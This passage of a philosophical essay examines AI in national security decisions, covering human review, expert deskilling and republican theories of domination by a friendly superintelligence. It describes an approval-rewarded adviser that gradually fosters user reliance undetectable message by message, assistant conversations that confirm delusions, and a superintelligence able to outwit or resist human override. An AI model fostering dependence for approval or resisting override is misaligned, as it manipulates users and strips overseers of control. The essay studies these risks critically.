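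In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, an opinion piece without new data, Clyde (2021) suggests that reviewers can't keep up with a machine and have no power over how it works. Clyde adds that an organisation with enough people to review every decision properly could have had those people make the decisions themselves.

If one official signs 400 arrest recommendations in an eight-hour shift, but each file should get half an hour, the ministry needs 25 officials instead. That is expensive, but not as pointless as Clyde implies, because the system may have picked those 400 people out of millions, which 25 officials could not have done by hand.

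Human review can also reduce errors but still leave too many. When staff worked with Michigan's fraud-detection software, a much smaller share of the accusations were false than when it ran alone, but many still were. The cadets' results are more encouraging, since they usually resisted bad advice. But they could see from a picture whether the advice was right, and an official who sees only a name and a confidence score has no comparable way to check.

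The most serious allegation about human review concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a person flagged by the AI system Lavender before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its software as a tool for analysts and said its rules required them to examine each target independently.

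Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence human commanders were willing to accept.

These accounts differ on what went wrong. If reviewers approved whatever the software produced, humans had lost control of the individual decisions. But if commanders knowingly accepted a high risk of error, humans were in control and chose badly, and the people they killed by mistake have a complaint about the error threshold rather than delegation. Neither side's evidence is conclusive, because anonymous testimony can't show how typical a 20-second review was, and a rule requiring careful examination doesn't show that anyone followed it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they refused approval would help a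 great deal, but they aren't public.

### Do experts get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI weakens expert performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

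Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

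With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was higher than their unaided rate in the same months but not higher than their rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials that seemed to show a benefit from AI may partly have measured a decline in the doctors it was compared with. A security agency could make the same mistake if it tested its system against analysts who had already relied on it for a year, because their decline would make the system look better than it was.

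The software may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The clinics that started with the highest detection rates saw the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of *advanced* adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

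Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, they still had the skill but used it less carefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A newer trial offers evidence against deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

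| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The less experienced doctors found more with the software's help, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

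Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the decline may be temporary, which fits the idea that the Polish doctors' attention lapsed.

But the Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence against deskilling than it seems. The software gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it, and people don't lose a skill they keep using. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

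Beginners might even learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with the software did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

This may apply only partly to Nadia and her colleagues. Doctors looking for adenomas and analysts looking for suspicious payments both search for something that is often absent, so their attention may lapse in similar ways. But a doctor can send a growth to a laboratory and learn whether it was an adenoma. An analyst who freezes an account may never find out whether that was the right decision, and so has less chance to notice a decline. Attackers also change their behavior to avoid detection, which bowel growths don't do, so an analyst's skill could go out of date even if it never faded.

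The larger difference is that the doctors kept doing colonoscopies, while Nadia has stopped making decisions altogether, so the medical evidence might understate the problem. That evidence also concerns the trained eye needed to spot an adenoma, whereas Vallor worries about moral judgement, such as the kind needed to decide whether to cut off a bakery's money. A study that lasts months also can't show the effect on supervisors who start work in twenty years and have never made such a decision.

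### Reliance in everyday conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and academic partners, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used AI to classify conversations by whether they *could* leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life.

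| Possible effect on the user | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076 per cent (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048 per cent |
| Borrowed value judgements | Between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent | None detected |
| Actions against the user's values | Between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent | 0.018 per cent |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Some users, for example, sent a partner a message the assistant had written and then told the assistant "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so.

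About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of one of these kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Even a rate of 0.076 per cent would amount to 76,000 conversations a day if a product handled 100 million daily.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. They also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

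The classifications are rough. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so moderate and severe cases could still be confused. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anybody became more dependent or lost an ability over time. Sharma and colleagues don't regard every lost skill as disempowering, since a person who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go.

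We can learn little about security work from these rates, because an official checking arrest files is in a very different situation from someone asking for help with a breakup. The ratings may be more relevant. If people approve of conversations that weaken their control, a ministry can't learn whether its officials have lost control by asking whether they are happy with the software.

### An adviser that only talks

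Approval also matters because developers use it to train AI systems. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out mathematically what could happen if an adviser's only reward is the user's approval. The adviser can only talk, and the user is always free to ignore it.

Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they follow it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes like this:

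new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε)

Here η is how strongly the message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The value of η is high for flattering messages and zero for a plain answer.

In the simplest version, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they would choose the hard task every time. If they follow the adviser in a share ε of rounds, and it might recommend the easy task, they can guarantee themselves an average of only 1 − ε per round, even though their goals haven't changed and nobody has forced them to do anything.

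The adviser encourages reliance if doing so increases its total approval across rounds. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser more also rate it more highly. In his example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. It also raises ε by up to 0.01, which raises approval by the same amount in every later round. Each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade.

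In a 15-round session, such a message in the first round earns the adviser about 0.097 in later rounds, less than the adviser gives up by sending it. In a 16-round session it earns about 0.102, which is more than the adviser gives up, so encouraging reliance becomes the better strategy. In a relationship with no fixed end, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser should encourage reliance for 64 rounds and then stop. By then the person follows the adviser 47 per cent of the time and can be sure of only 0.53 per round.

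No single message does much damage, so an inspector checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A test on the first day, when ε is zero, would also miss the problem.

This conclusion is deduced from assumptions, not observed. The finding about thumbs-up ratings makes one assumption more plausible but doesn't show that reliance causes approval. In the model, people either follow the advice or ignore it completely. Real drivers can do something in between, such as guessing from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choosing their own way round it.

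The loss is also a worst case, since a person whose well-meaning adviser always recommended the hard task would lose nothing in practice. (Whether exposure to the worst case is itself a loss of freedom is a philosophical question.) But Oberman leaves out the decay of skills through disuse, which would reduce what people can secure even if the adviser never encouraged reliance.

The model could apply to security work if agencies reward their systems in a similar way. If the ministry retrained its system every month on how often officials accepted its recommendations, the retraining would reward anything that raised acceptance, whether better evidence or a more persuasive summary.

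### What security agencies have not measured

In security, researchers have measured how often people accept bad advice about pictures of aircraft. The participants were cadets and members of the public, not serving officers, police analysts or border guards. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, far too short a time for a skill to fade. The claim that long use of AI erodes security staff's skills is inferred from medicine, where the two main studies disagree. The claim that officials could come to rely on an AI adviser without minding is based on consumer chats and a mathematical model.

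AI may also leave fewer skilled people simply because the work requires fewer of them, even if nobody's skills fade. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI targeting tool, the Maven Smart System, with only 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq War that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Those 20 people may be as capable as any of their predecessors. But if the software failed, or if the public wanted humans to do the work again, the army would have only 20 people with recent practice, compared with more than 2,000 before.

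## Is dependence on a benevolent protector a loss of freedom?

If only a handful of people can still do the work of a security AI, everybody else depends on it. Dependence isn't always a problem, since patients depend on surgeons and swimmers on lifeguards without being any less free. But suppose the national system improves so much that for ten years it stops every attack and never freezes an innocent person's account. The duty officers have stopped reviewing its freezes, and the law allows no appeal, because parliament saw no mistakes to correct. Elena, a journalist who often criticises the security ministry, has never had any trouble from the system, though it could cut off her money within a second. Has she lost any freedom?

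She has not lost what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. People are free in this sense as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, and nobody has stopped Elena. An older tradition, known as republicanism, gives a different answer. (The name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party.)

### The kind master

The Romans contrasted a free person with a slave under a master, or *dominus*. A kind master might let a slave do as he pleased all his life, but the slave would still need the master's permission. The republican philosopher Pettit (2026) gives a modern example in *Domination and Subordination*. An employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker speaks freely in Berlin's sense, but only because the employer allows it.

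Pettit's most familiar definition of domination, from 1997, has three parts. Someone dominates you to the extent that

1. they are able to interfere,
2. they can do so arbitrarily, and
3. they can do so in choices that you could otherwise make.

People hold arbitrary power if they can use it or not as they please, and nothing forces them to respect the interests and opinions of those affected. Even a wise and well-meant decision can therefore be arbitrary. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", as Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If you ask for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you, but on terms you set, so she doesn't dominate you. She would dominate you if she had taken the key herself because she worried about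 your health.

Nobody can control a state the way you control the friend, so citizens share control through voting and contestation, which means that those affected by a decision can effectively challenge it and have it changed. Republicans disagree about whether the person affected has to exercise some of this control herself. Some would accept control by others who take her side, or by well-designed laws (Lovett and Pettit 2019, *Preserving Republican Freedom*).

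Since total protection is impossible, Pettit offers the "eyeball test" as a rule of thumb for how much is enough. People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without any reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid person passes it even if he cowers before an equal, and a slave fails it even if he bravely defies his master.

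### Ten years without a mistake

The first condition clearly holds for Elena. For Pettit, interference includes removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one, deceiving the person about it, or threatening to do any of these. A freeze would remove her option of paying the rent.

The third condition holds too. Pettit cares most about basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need to live well, such as speaking, moving house, meeting others and making contracts. Elena couldn't do much of this without money. A protector with narrower powers might not meet the condition. Pettit describes lifeguards whom a council hires to deal with a few kinds of emergency, such as a swimmer with cramp. They would dominate people on the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, but they don't get that power from pulling people out of the water. A system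 that only blocked hostile traffic on the ministry's own computers would be like a lifeguard who only rescues people.

Whether the second condition holds depends on who controls the system, and a perfect record doesn't show that. A neighbouring country could run the same software with the same results, but allow anyone with a frozen account to go to court and have its parliament review the rules every year, with the power to end the programme. The two systems would have treated every citizen alike, but by Pettit's definition only Elena's would dominate anybody.

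A journalist whom the security system leaves alone still has a reason to care about depending on it. She can't be sure why it leaves her alone, so it would be prudent to stay on good terms with the people who run it, perhaps by softening her articles. This reason weakens as her trust in the system grows. Pettit also holds that one agent can dominate another who never finds out, so prudence can't be her only reason to care.

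The remaining interest is in living an ordinary life without needing anybody's permission. A claim based on that interest isn't empty in the way Sally's claim about the nursery rhyme was. People could reasonably reject a principle that let others hold unchecked power over their basic liberties, even if those others happened to use it well.

### The pets of a friendly machine

Sparrow (2023) applies republican theory to a far more powerful protector, a superintelligence, in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that such machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence "friendly", so that it would care about human interests.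 Sparrow thinks that success would not be enough, because humans would still be like pets, even if their owner were kind.

Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only when this was in our interests would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. Power that serves our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we can resist it.

Or the AI might ask us what we wanted and carry out our wishes, like a civil servant. Sparrow sees some merit in this suggestion, but points out that free citizens can do more than talk to their government. If it fails to convince them, they can check its power and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People who write about superintelligence usually assume that it could outwit any human attempt to restrain it. If so, we would be like the subjects of a king who holds referendums and has so far always respected the results.

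A third possibility is that engineers make the AI incapable of wanting to harm us. Sparrow distinguishes this from making an AI that could want to harm us but never will. That AI would still dominate us, however reliable its good will, because it could harm us if it changed its mind. He accepts that real incapacity is what our freedom requires, but he doubts that engineers could achieve it and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent. Making an AI's motives permanent also makes its idea of what is good for us permanent, and that idea may be wrong.

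Pettit's theory seems to allow for an AI of this kind. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that an inner obstacle can prevent domination if it disables a person the way a phobia does. A man with a paralysing fear of knives can't stab you, even if nobody is guarding him. But an AI with a similar inability to harm people could still override their choices for their own good. If Elena wanted to report from a war zone, a system that could not let her come to harm might cancel her plane ticket. Pettit treats this kind of paternalism as a clear case of domination, because somebody else's view of her interests replaces her own.

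### Should we want a good God to exist?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane to explain why it matters whether Sparrow is right. Passengers accept a small risk of a fatal crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligence would be a bad outcome, people could decide against developing superintelligence without estimating how likely it is to be friendly.

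Luck doubts that it would be so bad, and sets out Sparrow's argument roughly as follows:

1. Freedom is something that we should want.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The same reasoning can be applied to God instead of a superintelligence. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes God as able to do anything, knowing everything, and free of all irrational influences. A being who knows what is best and is never irrational will always do what is best, so God is also perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could prevent it. It would follow that we should not want a good God to exist. Many people would reject that conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but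 would like to. They have to reject one of the premises, and Sparrow's argument may depend on the same premise.

Sparrow's defenders could look for a difference between the two cases. Luck goes through the reasons Sparrow gives and finds that they all apply to God as well. God's goodness is no more of a safeguard than the benevolent dictator's. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. And if fixed desires stop something from being an agent, God isn't an agent either, because a perfectly good being can't have immoral desires. (Luck adds that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. This seems a good answer to Sparrow's worry about hardwired AI.)

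Luck also quotes an awkward passage from Pettit's 1997 book, where Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he recommends. Pettit may only have meant that humans find power hard to handle.

Sparrow's reasons don't cover some differences between God and an AI. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas an AI would be good only if its makers succeeded. But this difference concerns the risk of a bad result, so it supports an instrumental objection, which no longer applies once we assume that the AI is friendly. A believer might say instead that God has authority over us because he made us, whereas we would have made the AI. This could explain why God's rule isn't a usurpation, but it wouldn't show that people under that rule are free in Pettit's sense, since a slave whose master had every right to command him would still need permission for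 everything he did.

A more important difference is that somebody would have to build the AI. You can hope that a good God exists without doing anything to anyone, but a company that built a superintelligence would be putting everyone under a power they could not remove. People could object to this even if they would have been glad to learn that such a power already ruled the universe. Similarly, you might hope that a wise uncle will turn up to look after your affairs, and still object if your neighbours appointed him your guardian without asking you. Luck's parallel is about what we should *want*, so it could defeat Sparrow's conclusion without answering a rights-based objection, which is about what people may *do* to one another.

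The parallel won't persuade some people at all. Some atheists hope there is no God because they dislike the idea of a cosmic ruler, but some believers gladly call themselves servants of a God whom the Latin Bible calls *Dominus* ("master"). These believers can agree that God dominates them and deny that this is bad.

### Less than complete freedom

Luck's own solution is close to the believers' because it rejects the first premise as stated. Luck proposes that we should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

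Luck imagines two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humans develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and the humans decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligence. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

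A republican could reply that ordinary law already lets a state interfere with wrongdoers without dominating them, as when a court freezes an attacker's account under rules he had an equal share in making. This reply doesn't work for Luck's story, because humanity as a whole wants to attack and the victims have no vote. The story does show that it can be good for a community not to control its protector, but only for communities that would otherwise do something terrible. Elena isn't planning an atrocity, and the national system doesn't need unchecked power over her to stop people who are.

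Luck's other example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't avoid dominating their children, because removing their power to do so would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. She concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as they can. Luck uses the example only to show that domination can be permissible, not to claim that adults are like children. The example supports only a limited conclusion, because children eventually leave their parents' control and Elena never would.

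Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would leave us with less freedom, but disagrees with Sparrow about how much the loss matters. Their disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances do well to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

Suppose Elena's country went back to human analysts, whose decisions the courts can overturn, and each year they froze the accounts of 50 innocent people for an average of two weeks. The perfect system would freeze none, but it would leave all 10 million inhabitants under a power they can't check. Someone who counts only interference as a loss of freedom will prefer the system, while a republican will see a loss of freedom that the system can't make up for, however well it performs. If the system also prevented a bombing that the analysts would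 have missed, many people might reasonably accept that loss.

But the government can't justify Elena's loss in this way, because the neighbouring country has a court and gets the same results from the same software. If Gheaus's rule applies to states, they should dominate their citizens no more than protection requires. Elena can complain about the unnecessary domination even if she is grateful for the protection.

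### Who is the master?

Sparrow worries about a machine that nobody could stop. The national system, by contrast, needs the ministry's computers, staff and legal powers, and it may have no will of its own. Republicans usually describe domination as a relation between agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also discusses whether institutions, systems or ideologies can dominate people. If only agents can dominate people, and the system isn't an agent, then either someone else dominates Elena or nobody does.

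The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that rule by algorithm could make people freer, as Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination*. They reason that an algorithm has no will to impose, leaves officials less discretion in applying the rules, and is never hungry, proud or in a bad mood. An analyst might have frozen Elena's account out of a grudge, which software would not do.

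This argument overlooks a distinction in Pettit's 2026 paper between a state's power to treat similar people differently and its power to choose the rules that apply to everyone. Software may reduce the first power, but somebody still decides what counts as suspicious. If the ministry can add "publishes leaked documents" to the list, it has power over Elena even though the software applies the list impartially. Sparks and Jayaram accept a similar point about banks that use algorithms to decide on loans. They say customers must be able to challenge the results, or the algorithm might simply transmit the will of its creators.

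Pettit has a test for whether citizens share enough control over the rules. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind your house. If the public controls the government well enough, you have good reason to think this was just tough luck and didn't depend on anyone's ill will towards you. But if the ministry alone writes the rules that an impartial machine applies, someone whose account is frozen can't rule out that the ministry wrote them with people like her in mind, even if the freeze looks like tough luck.

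Writers on digital technology differ on who or what the master is. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) discuss the software that manages drivers and food couriers in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*. They argue that certain algorithms *facilitate* domination by sustaining a larger system of people and technology, which suggests that the algorithm is a means of domination and not the master. Hamilton blames the algorithms behind social media and advertising, as well as the companies that develop them, because both can influence what people think and how they vote without having to answer to those people.

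Maas (2025) argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that AI systems themselves dominate every citizen of a digital society, because people increasingly depend on them for their basic liberties and regulation is too weak to hold them to account. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, instead argues that the developers dominate the people who use their systems. In healthcare, for example, they do so because they hold the power to make decisions, the technology has limitations, and wider social structures favour them.

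Pettit's account of agency is broad enough to include some software. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representation of those circumstances. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a system that worked out its own responses to new kinds of attack would probably qualify. But Pettit also thinks that a dominator must be aware of its power. If the national system can represent an account only as linked or not linked to an attack, it is odd to say that it has the power to punish Elena for her articles. The ministry has that power as long as it can change the software.

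A private supplier may also have power. Once the country has no analysts left, a company could demand almost anything from the government by threatening to withdraw the system. Losing skills can therefore turn ordinary dependence into domination, even if the software itself is harmless.

It makes sense for a rights-based objection to start with humans, because every claim needs somebody with a corresponding duty, and it is doubtful that present software can have duties. Pettit says that people can complain of domination even when nobody is to blame for it, and that they should then take the complaint to whoever can put things right, usually the state. Elena can therefore hold her government responsible for leaving her under an unchecked power without first settling whether a minister, a company or a machine holds that power.

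Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, thinks that republicans have misdescribed the problem. He objects to *subordination*, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit's paper replies to him, and the two disagree about benevolence. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps even regretted his power, he would no longer subordinate her in Kolodny's sense, but he would still dominate her until the law changed.

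The two complaints also have different targets. Pettit accepts Kolodny's point that only a natural person can be somebody's superior, but he holds that any agent, including a state, can dominate people. Kolodny directs his complaint at officials, because he thinks the state is ultimately just other people. His complaint fits the national system, since Elena may well resent standing beneath the officials who run it. But his view seems to imply that a superintelligence with equal power over all humans, including ministers and its own makers, would subordinate nobody. Sparrow's argument therefore has to be a complaint about domination, which doesn't require a human master.

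### Do your neighbours dominate you?

If an unused power is enough for domination, Elena was dominated long before anyone built an AI, because any three of her neighbours could overpower her together. Simpson argues that the possibility of people combining in this way makes republican freedom impossible.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could force him to obey, though none could do it alone. In one version, one master wants to force him and the other two are too kind to help. The slave depends on the kindness of those two, so they dominate him. In another version, all three are kind. Two masters would now have to change their minds to put the slave in danger, instead of one, but he still depends on their good will and would do well to flatter them. Simpson argues that if the slave is unfree in the first version, he is also unfree in the second, and that anyone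 who lives among other people is in much the same position.

Republicans can't simply deny that people have power before they organise, because their own theory relies on that power. In the theory, the state protects Elena from her neighbours, and the people protect her from the state because they could resist it together. If unorganised citizens have the power to restrain a state, they can also crush an individual, so they dominate Elena. If they don't have it, nobody can restrain the state, so the state dominates her.

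Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has power only if its members know that they share an aim and know of a way to pursue it together. Suppose two men each want to attack a woman who jogs through a park. They could do it together, but neither knows about the other, and asking around would be risky. They might come to dominate her, but they don't yet. In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, by contrast, the white customers all know that if one of them orders a black visitor to leave, the rest will back him up, so they dominate the visitor even if nobody says a word.

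On this account, the citizens of a healthy democracy do have power over a government that attacks the constitution, because anyone who protests can expect support. They have no similar expectation of support for attacking Elena. Pettit now explains the difference in terms of plans. Drivers work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a shared plan for attacking cyclists.

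The reply works well for strangers in a park. It is less convincing for the three kind masters, who could reach an agreement with little effort. Lovett and Pettit say that the masters may not dominate the slave yet, but that he may still have good reason to fear them, because they could so easily become a group that does. This makes his fear depend on how *likely* they are to join forces. Republicans say that the slave of a single kind master is unfree however unlikely the master is to turn cruel, so it is strange that likelihood should matter so much when there are three masters.

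The reply also has a worrying implication for Elena. If people are safe from crowds because crowds find it hard to get organised, anything that makes organising unnecessary is dangerous. When the ministry had 400 analysts, a minister who wanted to punish her needed at least one of them to freeze her account and others to keep quiet about it. Nadia might have refused. Now the minister only needs somebody to change a setting. Sparrow (2026) similarly warns in *Slaves to the algorithms* that AI may be powerful enough to free governments from any fear of revolution.

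Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, because we can't avoid relying on one another's restraint. If he is right, Sparrow is too quick to say that benevolence is not enough, and an AI's good character might help to keep people free, just as their neighbours' character does. But Elena relies on the restraint of millions of people, few of whom could do her much harm alone and many of whom would defend her. If she relied instead on a single AI system that nobody could resist, one change in its character would be enough to ruin her.

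### Contesting what nobody understands

Suppose Elena's parliament copies the neighbouring country and sets up a court to review freezes. The court may make little difference if its judges can't tell when the system is wrong. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which a superintelligence has authority over a limited field, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. The system tries to fulfil its mandate, and humans are legally entitled to override or dissolve it.

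Rost argues that theories of legitimate authority assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can control a central bank because they can see whether it meets its inflation target, and they occasionally change its mandate. If they couldn't assess a superintelligence's decisions for themselves, they would have the right to override it but couldn't do so in practice. Other safeguards would fail at the same time, because following an authority's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require evaluating what it does.

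Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Rost thinks this would not address the problem if the domination came from the gap in ability itself. Pettit did not design his theory to explain what control could mean across such a gap, and Rost concludes that philosophers will probably need a new theory.

Rost argues that standards taken from democratic theory give mixed results for existing institutions, so they were not bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, for instance, while the European Commission shows some signs of domination despite many checks on its power. This argument is incomplete, because the standards may distinguish well between human-run institutions and still be impossible for anything much more intelligent than a human to meet.

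Rost may also overestimate how much control depends on understanding. You can dismiss a lawyer whose arguments you can't follow, because she can't stop you. Pettit's definition depends on whether you can stop the more capable party from interfering, not on whether you could do its job. Rost's superintelligence surpasses humans across a broad range of tasks, so it could probably resist them if it chose to. But the national system could be far better than any human at finding attackers without being able to resist a court order. Its judges don't need to match its skill to release an account, but they do need some independent evidence about when to release one, such as the invoices that explain a bakery's odd payments. This evidence will be hardest to find when the system has inferred an attack from millions of records that no person could read.

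## Can a society give up control of its own security?

Suppose Elena's government answers its critics by holding a referendum on whether the national system should take over all decisions about freezes, arrests and strikes, with no way for parliament ever to take them back. Seven million of the country's 10 million people are old enough to vote, and all of them do. After an honest debate, 4.2 million vote yes and 2.8 million, including Elena, vote no. The system is better at the job than the officials it replaces. Before the vote, Elena could complain that she lived under a power the citizens didn't control, but the government can now reply that the citizens chose it.

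Whether this reply works depends on which public tasks voters can delegate. Some tasks may serve their purpose only when a public official performs them, in which case no vote can delegate them to anyone else. It may also be that voters can delegate any task, provided they can take it back.

### Prisons and mercenaries

The idea that a state can't hand over certain tasks comes from a dispute about private prisons and hired soldiers. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law on private prisons. According to *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026), the court held that a prison company's economic motives were enough to violate human rights, even if inmates were treated the same as in a public prison.

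Harel (2007), in *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions*, objects to private punishment for a reason that doesn't depend on profit. He argues that when private people punish a criminal, they decide for themselves whether the grounds are sufficient, so the suffering they inflict no longer rests on the state's judgement. Harel (2012), in *Outsourcing Violence?*, extends this to hired soldiers, who must judge for themselves whether the war is justified before they can do their job, and so replace the state's judgement with their own. He adds that punishment by a private individual violates dignity because it subjects one person's will to another's.

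But public prison guards have judgement of their own too, and can resign if they think a sentence unjust. Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, respond by distinguishing between conforming to the state's order and executing it. They later developed the argument in a book, and as Volokh presents it there, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some acts have their value only if the right agent performs them. Punishment expresses a community's condemnation of a crime. A neighbour who locks a burglar in a cellar for two years doesn't express it, even if a court would have chosen the same two years. A war of self-defence is likewise an act of the sovereign.
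2. An act counts as the community's only if whoever performs it defers to the community's point of view instead of following their own.
3. Orders leave a lot open, so the people who carry them out need discretion. They can use it in the community's name only if they belong to a body of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and only if politicians can step in to guide them.
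4. Private contractors don't belong to such a body.
5. So contractors can't punish criminals or fight a country's wars on its behalf, however faithfully they follow instructions.

Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Inherently Public Goods*, conclude that private bodies can't provide certain goods even in principle. *Consequences Matter More*, a reply to Harel, suggests that this may not matter. Even if only state employees can "punish", we could choose private "schpunishment" if it had better results. This reply is inadequate if the state may lock people up only as a punishment, because schpunishment would then be a kind of kidnapping. It works better for most security decisions, which don't condemn anyone. If a ministry freezes an account to stop an attack, for example, the freeze has the same effect whoever orders it. Volokh notes that the law already lets private people do much to prevent harm.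 Shopkeepers may detain suspected shoplifters, and anyone may use force in self-defence.

Volokh mainly objects that a government could write whatever is missing into the contract, such as a requirement that a prison company follow public guidelines and accept a minister's instructions. And politicians can't step in to guide a jury, yet few people doubt that its verdict is a public act.

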